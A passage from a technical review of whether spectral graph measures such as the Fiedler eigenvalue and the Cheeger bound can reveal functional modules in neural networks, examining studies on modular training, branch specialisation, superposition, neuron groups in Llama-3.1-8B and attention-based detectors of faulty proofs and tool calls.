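which runs from 0 when every possible link exists to 0.5 when the modules are disconnected.

In the 2021 experiments, the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which leaves about 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction. The weight-mask measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. In the 2025 version, which used its own three measures, specialisation was likewise still weak when Q was above 0.4 and climbed sharply as Q neared its maximum.

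Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because the task requires so little communication. A hundred links used over several time steps can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the training discourages the modules from sending more than the task requires. Test accuracy in the 2025 networks rose with p. The threshold of 0.49 might be different for a task that required more communication.

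The measures can also miss a division of labour. In some of the 2025 networks, each module had its own readout, and the network's answer came from the more confident module. One module then often became the main decision-maker, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably specialisation too, but the measures score the decision-maker as unspecialised because it needs information about both digits.

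### The same thresholds as eigenvalues

Neither version of the study reports λ2, but it is easy to work out for an idealised version of the network. Count only the links within and between the modules, give every link the same weight, and spread the links between modules evenly. If each module has n neurons, every neuron has n units of weight inside its own module and pn units leading to the other, so a share p/(1 + p) of its weight crosses the cut. As in the earlier example of a layered network split into halves, the eigenvalue that marks the two modules is twice this share:

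λ2 = 2p/(1 + p) = 1 − 2Q

The share p/(1 + p) is also the conductance of the cut, so these networks meet the lower Cheeger bound exactly. If the links between modules are spread unevenly, the n-cut is still 1 − 2Q, and λ2 is the same or lower.

| Links each way, of 10,000 | p | Q | Conductance | λ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,765 | 0.176 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1,111 | 0.111 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
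| 101 | 0.010 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

A Q of 0.35, which Béna and Goodman describe as compatible with little or no specialisation, corresponds to a λ2 of 0.3. At a Q of 0.4, λ2 is 0.2 and the remaining eigenvalues are close to 1. Spectral bisection would easily find the two structural modules, and the large gap after the second eigenvalue would correctly suggest two groups, even though the modules don't do very different things.

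Counting the rest of the network makes the mismatch worse. In the 2021 design, each module also has 78,400 weights from its own image and 1,000 to its own readout, none of which cross the cut. Including these at equal weight lowers the conductance at a Q of 0.4 from 0.10 to about 0.012, which is very sparse for a trained network. In Inception-V3, the easiest of the ImageNet networks to divide in the shuffle tests, about 24% of a typical part's weight goes to other parts.

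These figures assume equal weights. Training could make the few links between modules much heavier than the links inside them, and λ2 would then be higher than the values in the table. The values are therefore a guide to the networks' design rather than measurements of the trained networks.

### Separable inputs and scarce resources

Specialisation also depended on the inputs, which a count of links does not measure. In the 2025 study, the modules specialised less when the two digits were more likely to be equal, because knowing one digit revealed a good deal about the other. They specialised more when the digits were replaced with letters and each module's letters came from a different set. Learning to recognise one set helps less with recognising the other, so a module gains less from learning both.

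The second factor was scarcity. With separate inputs, specialisation depended mostly on the number of links between the modules. When both modules received both images, it was much weaker overall and depended mainly on the number of neurons in each module. It appeared when the modules were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. A narrow layer between the modules and the output also increased specialisation, perhaps because the computation then had to be completed in the modules rather than in the readout.

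So the same p, and hence the same λ2 in the idealised graph, can occur with quite different degrees of specialisation. Specialisation can even change while a network is running. Béna and Goodman measured it at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a common readout. When the modules had many links between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It then stayed at the lower level with a constant image, but kept falling with noisy images, which give the modules something new to exchange at each step.

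In a further experiment, the two digits emerged from noise at different times. While only the first was visible, both modules came to represent it, even the one whose own input was still noise. When the second digit appeared, each module shifted to representing its own digit, and then the difference between the modules faded again. The weights stayed the same throughout, so a single partition calculated from them can't describe what the modules were doing at every step.

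*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* proposes a measure that adds up the ways a signal can travel from each input to each output over paths of every length. Applying it to networks with different values of Q could show where structure and function no longer match.

### Branches that do specialise

Networks with completely separate branches give a more encouraging result. The first two layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, form two branches with no links between them until after the second layer. Its designers split the layers to train the network on two graphics processors, and did not plan a division of labour. Yet in the first layer, one branch learned black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle, and the other learned detectors for broad patches of colour.

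*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have their first layers split in two, and when the training images show places instead of objects. The paper also examines another classifier, InceptionV1, which has nine blocks of four parallel branches. In one early layer, a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons contains all 9 neurons that distinguish colour from black and white. In the next layer, a branch with 96 of 480 neurons contains all 30 curve-related neurons. If features were assigned to neurons at random, the probabilities of these results would be below 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰, respectively.

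Those odds rule out luck, but not other explanations, such as filter size. Both branches use five-by-five filters, while their neighbours use smaller ones, and larger filters may be better for detecting curves. Voss and colleagues answer that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features. If filter size were the only cause, curve detectors would also collect in the first layer's five-by-five branch, and colour detectors in the second's, but they don't. In AlexNet's later layers, the specialisation is much harder to see. There seem to be dozens of small clusters of related neurons, each assigned to one branch or the other, and the researchers had difficulty ruling out that they were seeing patterns in noise.

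The proposed explanation for the clear cases is a feedback loop. If the first half of a branch happens to contain a few curve detectors, the second half can build more complex curve features from them, and training then favours more curve detectors in the first half. Related features end up in the same branch because features in one branch can't take input from another.

This is consistent with the results from two recurrent modules. Within a branched stretch of layers, p is zero, and Béna and Goodman also found specialisation at that extreme. But the standard of evidence differs, because Voss and colleagues identified functions from what neurons respond to and did not disable a branch to see which abilities the network lost.

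They also asked whether the branches create the division or whether ordinary networks already have it. Using a method closely related to spectral bisection, they took the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches, and calculated the matrix's singular vectors. These are the counterpart of eigenvectors for a matrix whose rows and columns stand for different neurons. The first singular vector separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, the same division as in AlexNet. The second appeared to separate fine patterns from coarse ones. When they trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, the branches differed in both respects.

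This is some of the better evidence that a spectral method can find a functional boundary using only the weights. But a singular vector shows the main way the neurons' connections differ, and the weight crossing the boundary may still be large. The example also comes from the first two layers, where it is easiest to tell what neurons respond to.

### Lowering the eigenvalues during training

Instead of building in a separation, researchers can reward one during training. The penalty that Filan and colleagues tried, the sum of the Laplacian's second, third and fourth eigenvalues, is the most direct application of the Cheeger bound. Training requires the gradient of the penalty, meaning how much it changes with each weight. For a symmetric matrix S with distinct eigenvalues, the gradient of an eigenvalue λ is

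∂λ/∂S = uuᵀ

where u is the eigenvector, scaled to length 1. The normalised Laplacian D⁻¹L isn't symmetric, so they used D^(−1/2)LD^(−1/2), which is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues. Carrying the calculation through to a single edge weight gives

∂λ/∂wᵢⱼ = ((xᵢ − xⱼ)² − λ(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)) / xᵀDx

where x is the corresponding eigenvector of D⁻¹L. The first term is large when the edge joins neurons with very different entries. The second is always negative or zero.

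In the graph of two triangles, the gradient of λ2 is 0.30 for the edge that joins the triangles and about −0.005 for the edges inside them. Gradient descent on the penalty would therefore weaken the joining edge quickly and strengthen the others slightly. The penalty reinforces the division already present in the eigenvectors, which in a layered network may be between early and late layers. The task affects the weights only through the ordinary loss.

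The experiment was small, with ten penalised and ten ordinary perceptrons trained on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. After pruning, the penalised networks were easier to divide but less accurate. Before pruning, the two kinds were about equally accurate (95.9% with the penalty and 95.7% without). The unpruned penalised networks had an n-cut for 12 parts of 8.93, lower than the 10.02 of ordinary networks but higher than the 8.14 of their own shuffled copies. The penalty had evidently changed the sizes of the weights in a way that makes a graph easy to divide, without arranging those weights into groups.

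A second method from the same study takes less computation and worked better for perceptrons, but had little effect on convolutional networks. Before training, it gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. It multiplies the starting weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which leaves the average size of the weights unchanged. The network is then trained as usual. For pruned digit networks with four hidden layers, the n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75, far below the 9.20 of shuffled copies, and test accuracy was 98.3%, almost the same as without the tags.

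The tags are random, so the structural groups exist before the network has learned anything. Any separate functions would have to develop to fit them, as the features did in AlexNet's branches. Filan and colleagues measured n-cuts and accuracy but did not test what the groups do under either method.

### Training for separation, and a claim withdrawn

Golechha and colleagues tested the function of clusters and changed their conclusion between versions of their work. The workshop version, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), reported that penalising links between clusters produced "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

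In a longer version from February 2025, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, first looked for clusters in ordinary networks. They treated each layer of weights as a graph with input neurons on one side and output neurons on the other, and divided it by spectral clustering. Their measure of separation, C, is the share of the layer's squared weight that stays inside clusters:

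C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With two clusters, C was about 0.6 for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. It was also 0.60 for the language model Pythia-70m, but with four, six or eight clusters, Pythia's C was slightly below chance.

Even the 0.6 may be no better than chance, because the chance level of 0.5 assumes clusters of equal size. If a random division puts 72% of the neurons on each side of the layer in one cluster and 28% in the other, the expected share is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60.

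Because clustering found so little, the researchers imposed groups instead. They divided the neurons of each chosen layer into equal blocks, regardless of what the neurons did, and trained the network to keep C high while performing its task. Starting from spectral clusters gave no lasting advantage over arbitrary blocks. Two rounds of further training were enough to raise Pythia's C from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly with a C of 1 in every component. Its embeddings suggested that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary network trained on that task, despite the complete separation in its weights.

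Clusters can be more connected than a high C suggests, because squaring the weights shrinks small ones relative to large ones. If the weights inside two equal clusters have size 1 and the weights between them have size 0.1, then C is 0.99, but 9% of the total absolute weight crosses the cut. In the recurrent networks with equal links, specialisation was still weak when 10% crossed.

The February version tested function by switching off one of four clusters, or all but one, and measuring the accuracy on each class. Some clusters seemed to specialise in particular classes. One was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. However, that version reported the test only for the network trained for separation. The revised version of July 2025, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, drops the claim about interpretability from its title and adds ordinary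 networks as a control. Groups of neurons in those networks also specialise in particular classes, so training for separation brings no additional specialisation.

An ordinary group could look specialised in this test. With three quarters of a layer switched off, a network may give the same few answers to most images. If it answers "deer" to everything, its accuracy on deer is 100%, even though it can't recognise deer, because accuracy on deer doesn't count the other images it wrongly labels "deer". Testing random groups of the same size, like the ones Hod and colleagues used, would show how much of the effect comes from these repeated answers.

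The design also did little to make the clusters specialise. In the CIFAR-10 network, each neuron that feeds the clustered layer receives information from the whole image, so every cluster can learn about every class. Similarly, in the recurrent networks where both modules received both digits, specialisation was weak unless the modules were very small.

Results for language models suggest that some clusters were redundant. Golechha and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text to separate into four clusters, then tested each cluster with the other three switched off. For about 30% of the examples, no single cluster in an ordinary model gave the right answer, compared with about 1% in the separated model. They first presented this as a sign that a separated model needs fewer modules for each prediction, but they also explained that, for many examples, three of the four clusters could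 each produce the right answer alone. Clusters that can replace one another are more like the twin digit classifiers than like specialists. Other parts of the model also stayed on during the test, and they may have been enough for many of the predictions.

The finding about circuit size did survive the revision. The researchers removed connections one by one as long as the network could still recognise a given class, then counted the remaining parameters. For CIFAR-10, circuits in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in separated networks, ranging from 33% to 90% across the ten classes. For handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38%. Smaller circuits should be easier to study. But a layer with four fully separated clusters has only a quarter of its possible connections, and that alone could make the circuits smaller. A comparison with networks that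 have equally few connections, but ungrouped, would show whether the grouping matters.

### Competition instead of weak links

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, retested the separation penalty on larger image sets and found that it lowered accuracy and didn't give the modules meaningful roles. They propose making the modules compete instead of penalising weights. Their method divides a layer of 512 neurons into 4, 8 or 16 blocks and, for each image, sets the output of every block to zero except the one with the strongest total response. Two extra loss terms, neither of which uses the class labels, encourage a clear winner for each image and make each block win about equally often.

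On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a block about three times as often as chance predicts. The method itself encourages some association with class, because the two extra terms reward blocks for responding to different images from one another, and images of dogs are similar. Still, each block has to do its layer's work alone on the images for which it is selected. When the researchers kept all the blocks on during training, the blocks also came to respond more strongly to certain classes, but they couldn't work without each other.

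The specialisation here comes from a rule about which neurons may be active together. The weight graph does not encode this rule, so its λ2 could be large even when the blocks do different jobs.

### Making connections costly

Another approach penalises connections and lets groups form without specifying them in advance. In brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, every neuron has a position in space, and the penalty on a connection grows with its length and weight. The training also swaps neurons' positions when this shortens the connections, because gradient descent can change weights but can't move neurons. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* lists this among the methods that produce modular networks, but notes that penalising connections wasn't enough without an additional technique of this kind. According to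 the paper, it is still an open question whether the resulting groups also have separate functions.

Newer work suggests that a plain sparsity penalty can at least make different functions depend on different weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained perceptrons with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of binary numbers. They silenced the weights one at a time to find the most influential ones for each task. Keeping only the weights selected for one task largely preserved performance on that task and damaged performance on the others.

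An L1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero, made these sets smaller and more distinct, whereas an L2 penalty did much less. The effect was strongest in the last of the three hidden layers. The median score for that layer was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, where a higher score means that a weight's influence is more concentrated on one task. The first layer remained largely shared, which fits the task, since all five calculations start from the same inputs but end at separate outputs.

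The earlier shuffle tests give some evidence that such networks are also easier to divide. When Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on sums of polynomial terms with an L1 penalty, the pruned networks had an average n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their shuffled copies. On digits, the same penalty had the opposite effect. A penalty on weights may make a division clearer when the task has reusable parts, but it can't create one. The sets that Shi and colleagues found, like the masks of Csordás and colleagues, consist of weights, so dividing the neurons might not separate them.

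The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues take the same idea much further, and their circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. But small circuits can still overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. If two circuits share a detector for quotation marks, for example, no division of the neurons can separate them completely.

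## Can separate circuits exist where no sparse cut does?

Two functions can share every hidden neuron in a network and still be independent. A network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two hidden neurons is enough to show this.

### A rotation that hides two functions

Leave out the ReLU for now, and write 0.71 for 1/√2. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, and the output layer rotates them back:

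h₁ = 0.71a + 0.71b

h₂ = −0.71a + 0.71b

first output = 0.71h₁ − 0.71h₂ = a

second output = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ = b

This is a variant of the earlier mixed network, with weights of equal size. Raising *a* by 1 raises h₁ by 0.71 and lowers h₂ by 0.71. These changes contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the second output, so they cancel. The first output subtracts h₂, so each change contributes 0.5 and the output rises by 1. Each output therefore depends only on its own input, although both hidden neurons carry both inputs.

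The cancellation depends on the minus signs, which the weight graph leaves out. The graph has eight edges of weight 0.71, connecting each hidden neuron to both inputs and both outputs. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 (four times) and 2, so λ2 is 1, the maximum for any graph in which some pair of nodes has no edge. By the Cheeger bound, every division of this network cuts edges whose total weight is at least half the smaller side's volume.

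Without the rotation, the same function needs only two separate chains of neurons, and λ2 is 0. For a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees,

λ2 = 2 sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ)

which is 0.03 at 1 degree, 0.30 at 10 degrees and 1 at 45 degrees. A single pair of independent functions can thus have any λ2 from 0 to 1. Rescaling neurons, as described earlier, can make a real link look weak. Rotation can make two unrelated functions look strongly linked.

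Biases make the example work with ReLU neurons if the inputs are bounded. If *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ lie between −1.41 and 1.41. Adding a bias of 1.5 to each keeps their totals positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The added constants cancel in the first output, and a bias of −2.12 removes them from the second. The graph doesn't include biases, so λ2 is still 1. The separation can fail for inputs outside this range. With *a* = −1 and *b* = −2, the first hidden neuron's total is negative, ReLU replaces it with zero, and the outputs are −0.56 and −1.56.

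The construction also works in a larger network with 256 inputs, 256 hidden neurons and 256 outputs. Every weight is either 1/16 or −1/16, and the signs are arranged so that the unwanted contributions cancel. The network computes 256 independent functions, and λ2 is still 1.

Whether training would produce such a network may depend on the weight penalty. An L2 penalty is the same for both versions of the two-input example, because the squared weights add up to 4 with or without the rotation. An L1 penalty favours the separate chains, because their absolute weights add up to 4, compared with 5.66 after the rotation. Shi and colleagues' comparison of the two penalties fits this, but their tasks shared inputs, so their result may have a different cause.

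### More functions than neurons

The rotated network has one hidden neuron for each function. In superposition, a network has more features than neurons. A minimal case has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden neuron without a ReLU:

h = x₁ − x₂

first output = ReLU(h), second output = ReLU(−h)

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are correctly 0.8 and 0. If both inputs are 1, h is 0 and both outputs are wrong. The scheme works as long as the two inputs are rarely active together. Because there is only one hidden neuron, no division of the neurons can give each function its own.

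Large networks have much more room for this. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream are nearly at right angles to each other. A model can therefore use far more than 768 directions with little interference between any two, provided few are active at once.

Circuits can also share whole neurons in different combinations. For example, nine neurons in a three-by-three grid can form 12 circuits of three neurons, with one circuit for each row, column and diagonal, including the diagonals that wrap around the edges. Any two of these circuits share at most one neuron. Dividing the nine neurons into separate groups of three would give only three circuits.

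Every pair of neurons belongs to exactly one of the 12 circuits. If each circuit links its three neurons with edges of weight 1, every neuron has an edge to every other. The graph's λ2 is 1.125, and even its best cut severs 62.5% of the smaller side's volume.

Ablating one circuit removes one neuron from each of nine of the other eleven circuits. If each circuit can tolerate losing one neuron, the ablation breaks only its target, so every pair of circuits passes the test of double dissociation. The grid shows only which neurons each circuit uses, and a working network would also need a way to stop activity in one circuit from setting off the others. But the tolerance to losing a neuron that the grid assumes does occur in a real language model.

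### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and score each neuron in its multilayer perceptrons by |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token.
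2. Keep the five neurons with the highest scores in each layer.
3. Repeat this for ten million prompts, and join two neurons if both make the list on the same prompt much more often than their separate frequencies predict.
4. Divide this graph with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, at six levels of detail.
5. Test the groups on new prompts by setting activations to zero.

The tests use KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions change. It is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. A group passes on a prompt if removing it changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7) and removing only the other perceptron neurons in the same layers changes it little (at most 0.2). Removing all the perceptron neurons in those layers must also change the prediction, because any group would look sufficient in layers that didn't matter. A few "always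 on" neurons, which rank highly on more than 20% of prompts, stay active in the last two tests.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing the group changes the model's top prediction for "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When the researchers kept only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 perceptron neurons in the six layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

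These neurons are partly interchangeable. On 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of its six neurons, with the other perceptron neurons in the six layers switched off. Removing any single neuron left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with the full group. Removing the strongest two raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Other groups are less robust. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

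The "an" group is not a complete circuit, because the attention heads and the other 26 layers kept running during the tests, supplying the group's inputs and using its outputs. The result is still strong evidence that a few neurons scattered through a model can have a distinct function.

Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, within at least four layers on 8.7%, and within at least twelve on 3.3%. For comparison, the researchers scrambled the groups' membership within each layer, preserving their sizes and how often each neuron occurred. In a smaller run, the scrambled groups passed on 2.91% of prompts and the real ones on 9.94%. Passing therefore doesn't always depend on having the right combination of neurons, perhaps because one strong neuron can be enough.

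Most of the groups have simple functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and assigned 42% to common phrases such as "each other" and 20% to lowering the probability of particular words. It assigned only 4% to retrieval and computation, though one group of eight neurons does addition. These labels may be inaccurate. The method can also miss behaviours, so the remaining 90% of prompts might involve small groups too.

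### Would a weight cut isolate them?

Separating the six "an" neurons from the rest of the network would almost certainly be a poor cut. In a graph of all the perceptron neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, connections could be weighted by Wang's measure C, which compares the direction one neuron writes in with the direction another reads from. Because the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, two neurons would have an average C of about 0.0125 by chance. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so each neuron has 444,416 possible partners in other layers, and its chance links would add up to about 5,500. Its links to the other five members of the group could add up to at most 5, because C can't exceed 1. At least 99.9% of the group's connection weight would therefore lead outside it.

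Discarding the chance-level links, as Wang did, would lower that figure. But the group must still receive a signal that the last word was "an" and send its result to the parts that determine the next word. A group of six has low conductance only if it is nearly disconnected from everything else, like the loose fragments in some networks trained with an L2 penalty. Those fragments do little for the rest of the network, but the "an" neurons strongly affect its predictions.

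The neurons in a circuit may not need strong links to each other. Neurons that make overlapping contributions to the same result can separately read from and write to the residual stream. Shilov and colleagues expect that some groups work in sequence, with each neuron using an earlier one's result, while others repeatedly reinforce one or two directions. Strong internal links are more likely in the groups that work in sequence.

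The Leiden algorithm assigns each neuron to only one group at a given level of detail. If a neuron takes part in several mechanisms, as in the grid of nine, the algorithm leaves it out of all but one. Pooling the groups from six levels allows some overlap, and it raised coverage from 5.7% of prompts for the best single level to 10.3%.

### Grammar and reasoning in the same model

Neuroscientists have reported that people use different brain regions for language and reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks about linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five about using language, such as naming a country's capital.

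The nodes of their graph are attention heads, multilayer perceptrons, the input and the output, and each node has an edge to every later one. For each task, they estimated how much performance would change if an edge carried the signal from an altered prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". They then kept enough of the most influential edges to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Averaged over the models, the circuits contained between 0.71% and about 3% of the edges.

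The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, and 0.11 both between two use tasks and between a form task and a use task. For circuits of equal size, 0.11 means that about a fifth of each circuit's edges also belong to the other. Two random circuits, each with 2% of the edges, would have an overlap of about 0.01. So the circuits overlap more than they would by chance but are mostly distinct, and the form tasks don't share one common circuit.

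Hanna and colleagues found more support for a division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and circuits for use did better on other use tasks. So circuits can have related abilities even when they share few edges.

If every connected pair of components counts equally, the whole graph has no sparse cut and its λ2 is exactly 1, as in the rotated network. The circuits are distinct because different edges matter for different tasks, and the pattern of possible connections doesn't include that information. The circuits may also share many components, since two circuits can use different edges of one attention head. Dividing the components would then split both circuits.

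The study also raises the concern that zeroing a component's activation can do damage unrelated to its job, because zero is an unusual value for many components. Shilov and colleagues used zeros, but their controls answer much of this concern for the "an" group. Zeroing six random neurons did little, and zeroing almost every neuron in the six layers outside the group left the predictions nearly intact.

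### Modules from skills and from shared activity

Bhandari and colleagues built their graph of Llama's parts from pruning experiments and labels, without using the connections between the parts. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed for questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets, then pruned a copy of the model for each dataset to see which weights it retained. Combining the two gives each part of the model, such as an attention or perceptron block, an importance for each skill. The link between parts j and k is

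Pⱼₖ = Σ (importance of j for skill s) × (importance of k for skill s)

summed over all the skills. Two parts can have a strong link even if neither sends anything to the other. The Louvain algorithm found groups in this graph, but many parts also had strong links to other groups. When the researchers trained the model further on particular skills, training every part gave better accuracy than training only the matching group. This is weak evidence for separate functions, and it depends partly on ChatGPT's judgement of which skills a question needs.

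Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, started from a table of activations instead of a graph, with a row for each neuron in a Qwen2.5 model and a column for each text. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and texts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons is most active on its own group of texts. It alternates between reassigning neurons and reassigning texts until nothing changes, and favours groups of similar size.

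In the 3-billion-parameter model, dividing the neurons into 10 modules produced one for algorithmic programming. With 20 modules, that module split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. To test the modules, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activity of each module. With 10 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 75% accurate, compared with 71% for groups from k-means and 61% for those from spectral clustering. All the methods grouped neurons by their activations, so the comparison doesn't show how well spectral clustering of the weights would do.

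The word "decoupled" can also mislead. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules would not overlap whatever the model's structure. As with any grouping by activity, only ablation could establish what the model uses each module for.

### Fiedler values of attention

Some researchers calculate λ2 for graphs whose nodes aren't neurons. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) makes each token of a text a node and weights the edge between two tokens by how much they attend to each other, averaged over both directions and all the heads in a layer. Each text gives a new graph for every layer. A low λ2, here from the unnormalised Laplacian, means that some group of tokens exchanges little attention with the rest, relative to its size. It doesn't mean that the model's neurons form separate groups, since the same weights give different values of λ2 for different texts.

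Noël used these graphs to distinguish valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The study ran seven language models on 454 proofs written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the average λ2 was 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones, a gap of 3.02 standard deviations. In most of the other models, a different spectral measure separated the proofs best.

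Two features of the data make this gap hard to interpret. People wrote the 154 proofs originally labelled valid, while language models wrote the 300 labelled invalid, so the measure could reflect authorship rather than validity. Noël also changed the labels of 33 to 51 proofs per model from invalid to valid, after the spectral method had classified them as valid. The stated reason was that Lean had rejected sound proofs because of technical problems such as timeouts. But an audit of 51 relabelled proofs classed about seven as incomplete, with text in which the model wrote that it had failed. Relabelling only proofs that the method classified as valid also makes the method look more accurate.

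A better control damaged 40 of the human proofs by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the average λ2 fell from 0.547 to 0.530, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations. This is evidence that λ2 depends on a proof's content as well as its author, though deleting steps also shortens the text. In a second control, the gap between 16 relabelled proofs and 16 faulty ones, all written by language models, was 1.30 standard deviations. The relabelled proofs came from those the spectral method had picked out, so the comparison is partly circular.

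For mathematical solutions written in ordinary language, the gap was 0.78 standard deviations. A threshold on the spectral measure classified 77.1% of them correctly, compared with 76.6% for always giving the more common answer. On a balanced sample, where guessing gives 50%, the threshold scored 68.4%.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) applies the same measures to tool calls, in which a model uses another program to do something, such as fetch a share price. A faulty call might name a function that doesn't exist. On 1,000 financial calls by Llama-3.1-8B, the best single measure for detecting faulty calls was λ2 in layer 29. Given one faulty and one correct call, it would identify the faulty one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

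The study's headline result, catching 98.2% of faulty calls, comes from another measure called smoothness, which compares the internal states of tokens that attend to each other. Of the calls it flagged, 23.6% were faulty, compared with 21.7% of all calls in the test. It must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, so it is nearly useless as a filter. Combining λ2 from the first two layers worked better. This caught 205 of the 217 faulty calls by flagging about 580 calls, while flagging that many at random would catch about 126.

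Noël describes the method as training-free, but setting its threshold takes 50 to 100 labelled calls for each use. The limitations section of *Geometry of Reason* calls the method a "correlation-based diagnostic", although the paper's abstract mentions a causal ablation. Neither study shows that changing λ2 would make a model's reasoning or tool calls more reliable.

### Dividing the inputs instead of the neurons

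A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions. Within a region, each hidden neuron stays either on or off, so the network's output is a linear function of its input. Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, treat each region as a node and join two regions if they differ in the state of exactly one neuron. They then use the graph's Fiedler vector to split the regions into two groups, and compare these groups with the two classes the network has learned to distinguish.

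The test used two small networks that classified points in a plane. The first, with two hidden layers of six neurons, separated an inner circle from an outer one. The second, with three hidden layers of five neurons, separated two interlocking crescents. Both classified every point correctly. The sign of the Fiedler vector gave the wrong class for 19% of the regions containing training data in the first network and 10% in the second.

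The errors disappeared when the researchers gave each region a weight of one plus the number of training points in it. If region i has weight mᵢ, the Fiedler vector then minimises

Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ mᵢxᵢ²

where the upper sum takes each pair of neighbouring regions once, and the balance condition becomes Σ mᵢxᵢ = 0. Regions with many training points now count for more. Without these weights, the many small regions near the boundary between the classes can affect the balance as much as the large regions that contain the data.

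The weights use the positions of the training points but not their classes, so the match isn't built in. However, Bosca and colleagues introduced the weights to fix the errors and tested them on the same two tasks. They haven't proved that the method works in general, and they report the division but not the size of λ2. A small λ2 here would mean that few borders connect two large parts of the input space. The cut separates kinds of input, and both sides use the same hidden neurons.

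### Comparison with the weight graph

| Graph | Nodes and links | Data needed | What a small λ2 would mean | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | Neurons, linked by the sizes of weights | None | Little weight crosses some division of the neurons | Some clusters are unusually important, but no double dissociation |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons that matter on the same prompts | 10 million prompts | Two sets of neurons rarely matter together | Ablation on new prompts |
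| Hanna and colleagues | Components, with edges chosen by their effect on a task | 500 examples per task | Few influential edges join two sets of components | Replacing signals outside the circuit |
| Noël | Tokens, linked by attention | The text itself, plus labelled examples for a threshold | Two parts of a text exchange little attention | None that changes λ2 |
| Bosca and colleagues | Neighbouring regions of the input space | Training points, for the weighted version | Few borders join two parts of the input space | None |

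The weight graph is the only one that needs no data, which was much of its appeal. The groups Shilov and colleagues found depend on the prompts they used, and a behaviour that is rare in those prompts can go unnoticed.

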